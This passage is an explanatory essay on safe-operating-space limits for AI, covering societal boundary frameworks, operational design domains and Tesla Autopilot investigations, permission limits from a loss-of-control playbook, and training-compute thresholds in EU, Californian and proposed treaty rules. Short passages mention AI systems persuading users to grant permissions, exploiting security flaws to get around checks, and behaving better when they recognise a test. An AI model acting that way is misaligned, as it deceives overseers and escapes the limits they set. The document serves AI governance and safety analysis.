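The calculation also worked only if AI use could be measured in units. In March the authors put computing power on this axis, by analogy with tonnes of carbon, but conceded that it is much less directly related to harm. They suggested, for instance, that a government might restrict computing for personal consumption and still expand it for healthcare. In May the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group was still writing about how much "compute" society could absorb, but it now writes about how much AI. The new wording is closer to what matters, since the same data centre can be used to screen for cancer or run scams. But nobody has proposed a unit for AI use in general, whereas people can count chips.

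### What a boundary on economic participation would need

Economic participation is one of the more promising categories, because governments already collect much of the data. It covers displaced workers, winner-takes-all markets, algorithmic wage-setting and surveillance, barriers to economic mobility, and a widening gap between those who adopt the technology and those who don't.

The only relevant figure in the March report is Thomä and Caldecott's estimate that, in a pessimistic scenario, AI could increase unemployment rates by 5–10%, especially in the short run. This is an estimate of possible damage, not of how much unemployment a society can stand. They presumably mean percentage points, but the unit is unclear. If unemployment starts at 5%, a rise of 5 to 10 percentage points takes it to between 10 and 15%, while a rise of 5 to 10 percent takes it to 5.5% at most.

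A usable boundary would start with an indicator. Fanning and Raworth track "income and work" with two: the share of people in societal poverty (living below a poverty line that rises with a country's typical income) and the share of young people who are not in employment, education or training. The youth figure is a reasonable candidate because it should rise if companies use AI in place of junior staff. But it would miss a fifty-year-old translator who loses all her clients, so it couldn't represent all of "income and work".

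The next step is to choose a reference level, which could be either a past level or the point of danger. Fanning and Raworth's data run from 2000 to 2022, ending about when large language models came into wide use, so they offer a baseline from before that. The youth figure improved by less than 0.2 percentage points a year over the period, so a sharp rise would stand out. A boundary, however, needs to be based on the point of danger. The Doughnut does not identify that point, because its standard, that nobody should fall short, is a goal. Finding it would require studying past crises to learn how much exclusion societies withstood before their institutions began to fail.

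Researchers then have to connect the indicator to AI, which is harder because young people also lose work in recessions. They could compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, but the result may depend on whose estimate of exposure they use. O'Neill and colleagues matched survey data on 417 occupations with two such estimates, one from 2013 and one from 2023. With the 2013 estimate, jobs that computers could more easily take over were clearly less satisfying and meaningful. With the 2023 estimate, more exposed jobs were slightly more satisfying and meaningful, though exposure explained only about 1% of the variation. Both estimates concern what machines could do, and employers may not have used them that way.

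The wider literature offers limited help. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, 768 of them on well-being. More than half of the well-being studies were conceptual, and only 28% were quantitative. Statistical work is more common on employment than on most topics, whereas 64% of the studies of social cohesion were conceptual. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) cites reviews that found no methods for anticipating AI's indirect, cumulative and long-term effects, which are the effects most of the 45 boundaries concern.

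The March report has the same gap elsewhere. It says that loneliness raises the risk of death by 26%, and suggests that a tipping point could harm health as much as turning most of the population into chain smokers. The 26% figure measures the effect of loneliness, not how much loneliness AI causes. The framework's "related technologies" also include social media and screen use in general, so much of the evidence is not about AI.

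Finally, the boundary needs an uncertainty range. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that evidence from past crises suggests the danger point is somewhere between 25 and 35% of young people out of work and education. The cautious end, 25%, becomes the boundary. If the rate would be 20% without AI, AI can add up to 5 points. If a recession raises that underlying rate to 24%, AI can add only 1 point, even though the technology hasn't changed. Now suppose the actual rate is 27%, and researchers can only estimate that AI accounts for between 1 and 4 points of it. Without AI, the rate would be between 23 and 26%. Society is over the boundary, and even a complete ban on AI might not bring the rate back down to 25%.

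### Boundaries that move

The thresholds of Silicon Boundaries are not fixed, which Thomä called the crucial difference from planetary boundaries. According to the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's launch statement, stronger regulation, better digital literacy, robust institutions, and investment in alternatives to life on a screen push the thresholds outward. They move closer when institutions weaken, regulation falls behind, people lose the social ties that help them cope, or companies design products to exploit vulnerabilities. The group has since added better training to the factors that push them outward.

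This is plausible, and it fits the car example, where the safe speed depended on the brakes. The contrast with climate is a little overdrawn, though. Thomä gives 1.5 and 2 degrees as examples of physical thresholds, but governments chose these limits, and Rockström and colleagues already accepted that where a boundary should be set depends on how well societies cope. Still, climate scientists can study how ice responds to heat, which doesn't depend on the quality of a country's institutions. It isn't obvious that any part of society responds to stress in such a fixed way.

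How much does adaptation help? Suppose that a country uses half as much AI as it can absorb, and that its use grows by 40% a year. If its capacity stays the same, it reaches the boundary in about two years. If regulation and training raise capacity by 10% a year, it gets there in just under three. In general the time left is

ln(capacity/use) / ln((1 + growth of use)/(1 + growth of capacity)),

with both growth rates as fractions. The country stays inside for good only if its capacity grows at least as fast as its use. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group makes the same point in a set of small charts, in which one path of AI use leaves the safe space whenever that space stays flat or shrinks.

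A fixed limit will be too strict for a country that has adapted and too loose for one whose institutions have decayed. A limit that moves with a society's capacity to absorb AI avoids this problem, but there is no agreed way to measure that capacity. Companies that want to expand also have an incentive to promise that training and regulation will follow, and a new model reaches millions of people long before a school system has changed its curriculum. A regulator could therefore count only capacity that already exists, raising the limit only after the relevant indicator had held steady for some years and lowering it as soon as the indicator worsened.

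AI also affects society's capacity to absorb it. Thomä and Caldecott leave open whether these technologies will push their own boundaries outward or erode the conditions needed to deploy them safely. O'Neill and colleagues give an example of erosion, in which AI misinformation weakens institutions and they then oversee AI safety less well. In that case, crossing a boundary lowers the limit, so a country that overshoots slightly may have to cut back by much more than the overshoot to get back within it.

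The most serious objection is that, without numbers, the framework can fit any outcome. If AI use doubles and society stays stable, one can say the boundary moved outward. If society becomes unstable, one can say it moved inward. Evidence could count against the framework only if thresholds and measures of capacity were published in advance.

### A floor as well as a ceiling

Since May, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group has added a lower limit to its safe operating space, arguing that society also loses by using too little AI, "in forgone benefits and in stranded capital built for greater use". The forgone benefits are a fair reason for a lower limit, since patients may die without a treatment that AI could have helped to find. Stranded capital is a weaker reason. If people use less AI than investors had built for, the investors lose money, but that hardly makes society unsafe unless the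 losses are big enough to cause a financial crisis, which the framework already has a category for.

The Doughnut also has a lower limit, based on human needs. The economist Kate Raworth created it in 2012 as two rings. The inner ring is a social foundation, below which people lack essentials, and the outer ring is an ecological ceiling made up of the nine planetary boundaries. The safe and just space lies between them. Fanning and Raworth now use 35 indicators across 12 social and 9 ecological dimensions. Humanity is outside the space on both sides. In 2022, the social shortfalls ranged from 9% of people without electricity to 75% who perceived widespread corruption, with a median of 35%. The median ecological indicator was almost twice as far from its pre-industrial level as its boundary allows.

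O'Neill and colleagues lay a scenario of AI development over this picture.

| | AI improves | AI worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Social foundation | Health, education, energy access, connectivity | Employment, equality, social cohesion |
| Ecological ceiling | Land conversion, nutrient pollution | Climate change, water use |

In the scenario, new technologies help people in some respects, but the unequal distribution of the gains hurts them in others. Precision agriculture needs less land and fertiliser, while data centres use more water and add to carbon dioxide emissions. Only the 2022 baseline values are measurements. The authors call the scenario hypothetical, and it illustrates how one might use the framework.

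The directions at least match what researchers expect. In the review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues, 51% of the studies on health took a positive view of AI's effect, while 57% of those on inequality, 51% on social cohesion and 48% on employment took a negative one. But these percentages count opinions in the literature, mostly from before 2025, not measured effects. The two papers also share two authors, so one is not an independent check on the other.

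The Doughnut differs most from Silicon Boundaries in how it treats trade-offs. O'Neill and colleagues want AI policy to follow "satisficing", by which they mean meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. Gains on one threshold can't offset losses on another, so better health does not make up for lost jobs, whereas under the Oxford definition it could. This makes the Doughnut stricter, and also easier to check because nobody has to convert health and employment into a common unit. However, it also leaves no way to judge a mixed scenario like the one in the table as a whole. Humanity is already outside the space, so the rule "stay inside" can't decide anything yet, and "move closer" doesn't settle cases where some dimensions improve and others get worse.

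Economic models could at least estimate the size of the changes. *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning* (2025) discusses one family of models, in which the aim is to reach every social threshold without exceeding the environmental ones, rather than to maximise GDP. O'Neill and colleagues propose running AI scenarios through models of this kind.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest policies that cap resources, such as a limit on data centres' energy use or a "compute budget". Creutzig, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health*, also focus on regulating data, energy and compute. An energy cap would directly limit one of the pressures in the scenario. It would do much less for employment or social cohesion, because a system that replaces a thousand clerks may need very little electricity. O'Neill and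 colleagues rely on other measures for those problems, including job guarantees and shorter working hours. These measures are part of a broader argument against economic growth as a goal. Many economists reject that argument, but one can use the Doughnut's indicators without accepting it.

The indicators are also slow to show harm from AI. Fanning and Raworth published data for 2022 in October 2025, a three-year lag, which is long for a technology that changes every few months. Most of the indicators also register harm only after it has happened. The Doughnut measures peace and justice by perceived corruption and the homicide rate, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would change neither until someone used the weapon. Silicon Boundaries lists such capabilities under safety and security but does not set a limit on them.

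## Operational design domains: permitted conditions for automated driving

Engineers design an automated driving system to work under specific conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). One system's domain might be motorways in daylight and dry weather at up to 100 km/h. ODDs are safe operating regions, and regulators already build rules around them. Car makers can set these limits more easily than the limits in Silicon Boundaries can be set, because they cover one machine instead of a whole society and a car can measure many of the relevant conditions as it drives.

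### How standards describe a domain

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs driverless vehicles, lists conditions that the vehicle must be able to recognise: rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, the type of road and, where it applies, the geographical area. The manufacturer sets the limits on these conditions and must show that the vehicle creates no "unreasonable risk", defined as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would create in comparable situations within the same domain. If the vehicle can't meet this standard in snow, the manufacturer can exclude snow from the domain.

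An international standard from ISO (2023) gives a common format for specifying a domain. It arranges the conditions in a hierarchy and covers both static attributes and ones that change during a journey. The standard is mainly for systems that drive themselves under some conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. A system that could drive anywhere (Level 5 on the industry's scale) would have an unlimited domain, with no conditions to specify.

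Global rules are following soon after the European ones. According to UN News (2026), new United Nations rules require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a draft that requires manufacturers to describe the domain's geography, roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic. One part of the rules was still a draft in July 2026, when the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object.

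The conditions in an operational design domain can interact. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records an April 2026 proposal to reword a sentence in the guidance for these rules to make clear that the values of attributes can depend on each other, as well as the attributes themselves. A domain therefore doesn't have to set an independent range for each condition, but the manufacturer still has to work out which combinations of values it includes.

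### Detecting the edge and stopping

Even if a driver's manual describes a domain perfectly, the car may not detect that it has started to snow. A draft of the ISO standard, *Road Vehicles* (2022), expressly left out how to monitor the conditions. The European regulation, by contrast, requires the vehicle to detect when a condition no longer holds and to anticipate when it is about to leave its domain.

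When the vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain, it performs a "minimal risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop in the safest place available and alerting any operator. The regulation sets a target of braking no harder than 4 m/s² during this manoeuvre, unless something has failed severely. The vehicle may drive on only after its own checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. China's new mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, similarly requires cars that rely on a person as backup to bring themselves to a safe state if that person doesn't take over.

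Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a car because a stationary car is usually less dangerous than a moving one. But stopping can be unsafe in places such as tunnels and level crossings, which is one reason to anticipate an exit from the operational design domain instead of waiting for it.

### Speed, visibility and braking together

A simple calculation shows how three conditions set one boundary. Suppose a car must be able to stop for a stationary object as soon as its sensors can see it. If the car travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a, it needs a distance of

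vt + v²/2a.

Setting this equal to the clear view ahead, D, gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at.

The table uses a reaction time of half a second. One column uses the European braking figure of 4 m/s², and the other assumes a slippery road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s².

| Clear view ahead | Highest safe speed, braking at 4 m/s² | Highest safe speed, braking at 2 m/s² |
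|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 95 km/h | 68 km/h |
| 50 m | 65 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 25 m | 44 km/h | 33 km/h |

Suppose the manufacturer instead wrote two separate limits, a speed of at most 95 km/h and a view of at least 50 metres. A car at both limits would obey the rules and, braking at 4 m/s², would hit the object at about 72 km/h. (It could brake harder in an emergency, or swerve, so the real outcome might be better.)

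The car also needs advance warning of changes in driving conditions. If it is travelling at 95 km/h and a fog bank ahead will cut visibility from 100 to 50 metres, it has to slow to 65 km/h before entering the fog. Reacting and braking to that speed takes about 60 metres, so a car that detects the fog only after entering it will be going too fast.

Reaction time matters just as much. If the system depends on a person who takes 2.5 seconds to look up and brake, the safe speed with a 50-metre view falls from 65 to 44 km/h. The driver's attention is therefore one dimension of the safe region for a car that relies on human supervision, even though it is not a road condition.

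### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot is one of these supervised systems. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road. European rules published on EUR-Lex treat such systems as assisting the driver, never replacing them, so Autopilot doesn't have to handle leaving its domain by itself. Tesla told regulators that it intended the steering feature, Autosteer, for motorways and similar controlled-access roads, unless drivers use it with a separate city-streets feature. But the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

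In August 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after cars using it had hit emergency vehicles parked at crash scenes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 106 crashes closely. In about a quarter of them, the main factor appeared to be drivers using Autopilot in conditions where the owner's manual warned of limitations, such as rain, ice or roads other than motorways.

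The investigators then reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). They set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or data were missing. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road in low-grip conditions, such as on wet roads. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering, often without realising it. Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

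Many of these drivers had time to react. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. At 95 km/h a car covers about 130 metres in that time, more than the 100 metres it needs to stop in the calculation above. But in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

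Tesla monitored its drivers mainly by checking that they had their hands on the wheel, which turned out to be a poor measure of attention. In 37 of the 43 crashes with detailed logs in the 2022 review, the logs showed the driver's hands on the wheel in the last second. Most of the drivers who hit emergency vehicles had met the system's requirements and had received no warning until the final minute, if at all.

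NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that did much of the driving. People are more likely to stop watching the road when a system drives smoothly, so a smoother system needs stricter checks on the driver than a clumsier one.

The crash counts don't show how dangerous Autopilot was compared with ordinary driving, because they don't include the distance driven. Tesla didn't know about every crash either. Its cars mostly sent crash data when an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. The investigators therefore relied on how the crashes happened and avoided simple comparisons of crash rates between manufacturers.

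### The recall and what followed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, almost all those with Autosteer that it had built for the US market. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) accepts that the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", although the company did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access roads, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

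The update did not stop drivers from using Autosteer outside its intended conditions. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* tells owners that neither the recall nor the remedy disables Autosteer. A stricter remedy could have used the car's position to restrict Autosteer to the roads Tesla had designed it for, but some owners who used it on other roads without trouble would no longer have been able to do so.

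Four months later the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. Distribution was hardly the problem, since about 98% of the cars had received the update by October 2024 (NHTSA, 2025).

A separate investigation concerns the edge of the domain more directly. Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), relies on cameras and has software to detect when their view is impaired. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), NHTSA is concerned that this software failed to detect glare, dust and similar conditions, or warned the driver only just before the crash. One of the nine crashes that prompted the concern was fatal. In March 2026 the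 agency moved to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall. Tesla had already improved the software, but its own analysis suggested the new version might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

### Driverless services

Nobody on board a driverless taxi or shuttle is expected to take over, so the operator and the vehicle itself have to enforce the limits of its domain. The European regulation covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in particular car parks. The operator can refuse any trip that would leave the area, and the vehicle must stop by itself if the weather becomes unsuitable, even if a passenger wants to continue.

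It is hard to tell from crash rates alone how much a driving system improves safety, because some roads are more dangerous than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per 10 million km in cities and 2 on motorways, while a driverless taxi in the city has 3 and a driver-assistance system on motorways has 2. The taxi has the higher crash rate, even though its rate is half that of human drivers on the same roads and the assistance system's rate only matches theirs.

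A fair comparison of crash rates between driverless taxis and human drivers would match the weather and time of day as well as the roads. If the taxis don't run on icy nights, the human figures should leave out icy nights too. Otherwise the service gets credit for avoiding journeys that people may still make by other means, possibly in more danger. Companies also need to count the same kinds of crash, since one that reports every scrape will look worse than one that reports only crashes in which airbags deploy. Even a well-matched comparison couldn't separate the effect of the operating restrictions from that of better sensors or of removing the human driver.

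A company expanding its service might reasonably argue that a new city with the same kinds of road and weather already lies within the domain. Under proposed UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this would be acceptable in some cases, but the company would have to amend its safety case where traffic laws or driving behaviour differ from those it has shown the vehicle can handle.

### A domain for a general AI system

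In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending operational design domains to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that a general model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk without knowing what people will use it for. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, much as aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying a generic "vehicle" for every purpose.

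Each assessment covers five categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Application | Health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | End users, people the model makes decisions about, human reviewers |
| Vector | Training data, the model itself, its interface |
| Protected characteristics | Age, race, disability |
| Assets | Data, money, computing equipment |

Assessors go through the categories, look for hazards that arise when categories interact, and rate each hazard by likelihood and severity. They then propose measures to reduce the risk and rate it again, repeating until no unacceptable risk remains. In one example, a developer trains a skin cancer classifier on data that under-represents some groups, and someone uses it on a patient with non-white skin. The hazard combines health, an end user, training data and race. Khlaaf rates it "critical" in severity and "probable" in likelihood.

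The method is laborious because it considers how factors interact. Khlaaf lists 8 kinds of user or agent, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, counting only the main entries under each heading. That gives 6,384 combinations for a single application, though assessors could dismiss most of them quickly. The ratings are also only as good as the estimates of likelihood, and Khlaaf leaves how to make those estimates to future research.

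A more basic difference from driving is that these categories help people find hazards but mostly don't set limits that a system could check while running. A car can measure visibility, but a chatbot approved for office work has no comparable way to detect when a request to "tidy up these notes" has turned into medical advice, and the user may not notice either. It is also less clear what an AI system should do when it reaches a limit. Refusing to answer is usually safe, but an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

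Engineers can list the main features of a road before anyone drives on it, although roads are not fully predictable. BSI (2023), the British standards body, distinguishes the domain that engineers designed for from the conditions a vehicle will meet, some of which may lie outside that domain. A company that sells a general AI model for any lawful purpose has no comparable list of conditions, and is in much the same position as the maker of a car with an unlimited domain.

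### Limiting tools and permissions instead

*The Loss of Control Playbook* develops a way for companies to limit what an AI system can do without predicting its tasks. The paper, by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposes limits on three things outside the model: its deployment context (where and for what purpose people use it), its affordances (the tools and actions available to it) and its permissions (what it may do with them). The argument for starting with these limits is that methods for measuring a model's capabilities and tendencies are still too immature to base rules on.

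An email assistant's deployment context might be the sales department of a small company. Access to the mailbox is an affordance, and the assistant's permissions let it read messages and write drafts but not send them. The company can't foresee every request from staff, but it can be confident that the assistant won't email a customer by itself, provided that the software enforces the restriction and has no flaw that lets the assistant bypass it. The playbook recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires, a long-standing rule in computer security called least privilege.

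This answers much of the objection about open-ended tasks. A computer can check a permission each time the system tries to act, much as a taxi's software can check whether an address lies inside the service area. A company that merely tells its staff to use the assistant for drafting has set a limit that software does not enforce, like the one in Tesla's owner's manual.

Permissions interact, however, so reviewers need to consider the whole set, including what other systems can do with the assistant's output. For example, an assistant that can both read confidential files and browse the web can leak those files, even if a reviewer approved each permission separately. If it couldn't contact the outside world, it would have no direct way to leak them, and if it couldn't read the files, it would have nothing to leak. The playbook recommends testing for failures that spread between connected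 systems, particularly in settings such as critical infrastructure, the military and AI research.

Some harms also require no special permissions. For example, a model can give someone workable instructions for making a weapon just by producing text. The person who reviews and sends the assistant's drafts may also stop reading them after the first hundred good ones, as some Tesla drivers stopped watching the road. Under the playbook, companies should weigh any reduction in human oversight against its benefits, but it gives no formula for how much supervision a given set of permissions requires.

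Apollo Research expects the limits to loosen over time. Companies will gain more from a capable system if they give it more access, and competitors may do so first. A future system might also persuade users to grant it permissions, or exploit a security flaw to get them. A company could slow its own loosening of the limits by requiring a new review for each added permission, but that wouldn't help against a system that had found a way around the checks.

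## Training-compute thresholds: limits on one quantity

Permissions restrict what an AI system may do once it is running, but lawmakers have mostly focused on the amount of computing used to train the model. Training adjusts a large model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts its training data well. Compute thresholds are based on how many operations (FLOP) this takes. The best-known thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California. Crossing either one gives the developer extra duties but does not make the model illegal.

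### How developers count

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

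6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than three and a half times the European line.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, runs at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

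The formula 6 × parameters × tokens works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the smaller parameter count, well under the European threshold, and 6 × 10^25 FLOP with the larger one, well over it. An outsider who knows only the total parameter count could therefore overestimate the training compute by a factor of 18.

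Developers also have to know which compute to count. Under the Commission's guidelines, they should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
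| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a parent model that the new one learns from by distillation |
| | Exploratory experiments that only teach the staff something |

An estimate of training compute needs to be accurate only to within 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25, and stay under the 10^25 threshold. This margin matters for a company that plans its training run to finish just below the threshold, though it matters little for models at ten times that level.

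### What crossing a line triggers

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate compute in advance, the notice may be due before training begins. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyber-attack.

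These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. It bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the European Commission decides. The developer can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as grounds for exemption. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities,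 when it introduced the model. Restricting access can help a developer meet its duties, but it doesn't remove them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release such a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

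The revenue test adds a second dimension, but it mainly measures who can afford the paperwork. At the speed in the Commission's example, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, or roughly $112 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A start-up with wealthy investors and no product could pay that, and in California it would have lighter duties than an established company with an identical model. Revenue does give some indication of how many people use a company's products, which affects the harm a model can do, but only after the company starts selling them.

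### The case for counting compute

A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, when plans are still easy to change, but can test the model's capabilities only once it exists. Koessler and colleagues value compute for this reason, although they consider it a very imperfect proxy for risk.

The amount of training compute is also fairly hard to dispute. A training run leaves chip purchases, electricity bills and usage logs, whereas two experts can disagree for months about whether a model gives real help to a weapon maker. A model also can't change how many operations its developer used to train it, while some models may recognise a test and behave better during it, a problem Osogami raises. The developer could still lie, so an inspector would need access to the records.

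The measure also has some scientific support. Most large language models share the same basic design, the transformer, and researchers have found regular relationships between compute and performance, known as scaling laws. Multiplying parameters by tokens also lets a regulator set one threshold instead of separate ones for model size and data. Finally, companies can predict whether a rule will apply to them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the most advanced models by their performance, but acknowledge that proxies such as compute, revenue and spending are often easier to administer.

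None of this supports one threshold over another. Osogami calls 10^25 and 10^26 arbitrary and without scientific grounding. In planetary-boundary terms, training compute is the control variable, but there is no estimate of the level at which danger begins.

### A proposed treaty with a real ceiling

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, propose much stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

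| Training compute | Rule | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI proposal | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23, if the model generates language, images or video | EU guidelines | Usually counts as a general-purpose model, with duties on documentation and copyright |
| 10^24 | MIRI proposal | Ban on training |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 | California, and New York from 2027 | Safety reporting, with more duties or coverage depending on revenue |

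The proposed ban therefore starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU begins to presume systemic risk. The MIRI researchers admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they choose a low limit because one set too high could be catastrophic. The carbon dioxide boundary is cautious in the same way, but evidence from past climates supported it.

To make the ceiling enforceable, the agreement would also limit chips. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed used above, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Lower-precision arithmetic could halve these times. A hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore complete a run that should have been monitored, but would probably be too slow for a banned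 one. Several such clusters working together could finish a banned run sooner.

Scher and colleagues would add restrictions on AI research, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. In doing so, they concede that a ceiling on compute alone would not hold. Restricting research is much more intrusive than counting chips.

### How the same compute buys more

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. If that trend has continued since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at that time using about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The range of halving times puts the figure between about 2 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.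 On the central estimate, even MIRI's proposed ban would now permit training an equally capable model.

A model can also perform better when it uses more computing to answer a question. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on a set of reasoning puzzles. With the same training compute, the model solved 75.7% at one setting and 87.5% at another that used about 172 times as much computing per puzzle. Brundage and colleagues cite computing during use, along with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as a reason why a limit tied to pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, can go wrong. The EU's count of training compute includes reinforcement learning, at least when it updates the model, but not computing during use.

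Osogami argues that regulators would have trouble capping the compute spent on each use of a model because it is hard to define a single use. One agent can save its results for another to continue from, many copies can work on the same problem, and an agent that keeps learning blurs the line between training and use. Osogami would instead limit how many steps an agent may take without a human, which is a limit on autonomy.

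Distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap. Suppose a parent model with 400 billion parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The parent then generates 1 trillion tokens of private training data for a student, which takes about 8 × 10^23. The student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, including the parent's, which takes 1.8 × 10^24. The student's official total, including data generation, is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the European threshold. Adding the parent's training would raise it to about 5 × 10^25, five times the threshold.

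Counting all of the parent model's training compute would make the opposite error, because a small student model would be assigned a very large total even though it learned only a little from the parent. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 compromised by covering a distilled model if its parent was above the threshold and the student's own compute cost more than $5 million.

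Modifying someone else's model raises a similar problem. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company normally becomes responsible as the provider of a modified model only if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning a model to ignore its safety training is one of the most dangerous changes, but it takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so it is among the least likely to make a company responsible as the provider.

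Specialised models are a different kind of gap. A model that designs proteins could be dangerous if misused, even if it can't hold a conversation. ESM3, a 2024 protein model cited here only to show scale, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Training such a model with more compute would not necessarily bring it under the EU's systemic-risk rules, because these cover only general-purpose models. The European Commission gives a model of weather or physical systems as an example of one the rules don't cover, and a model trained only on biological sequences would probably be excluded for the same reason.

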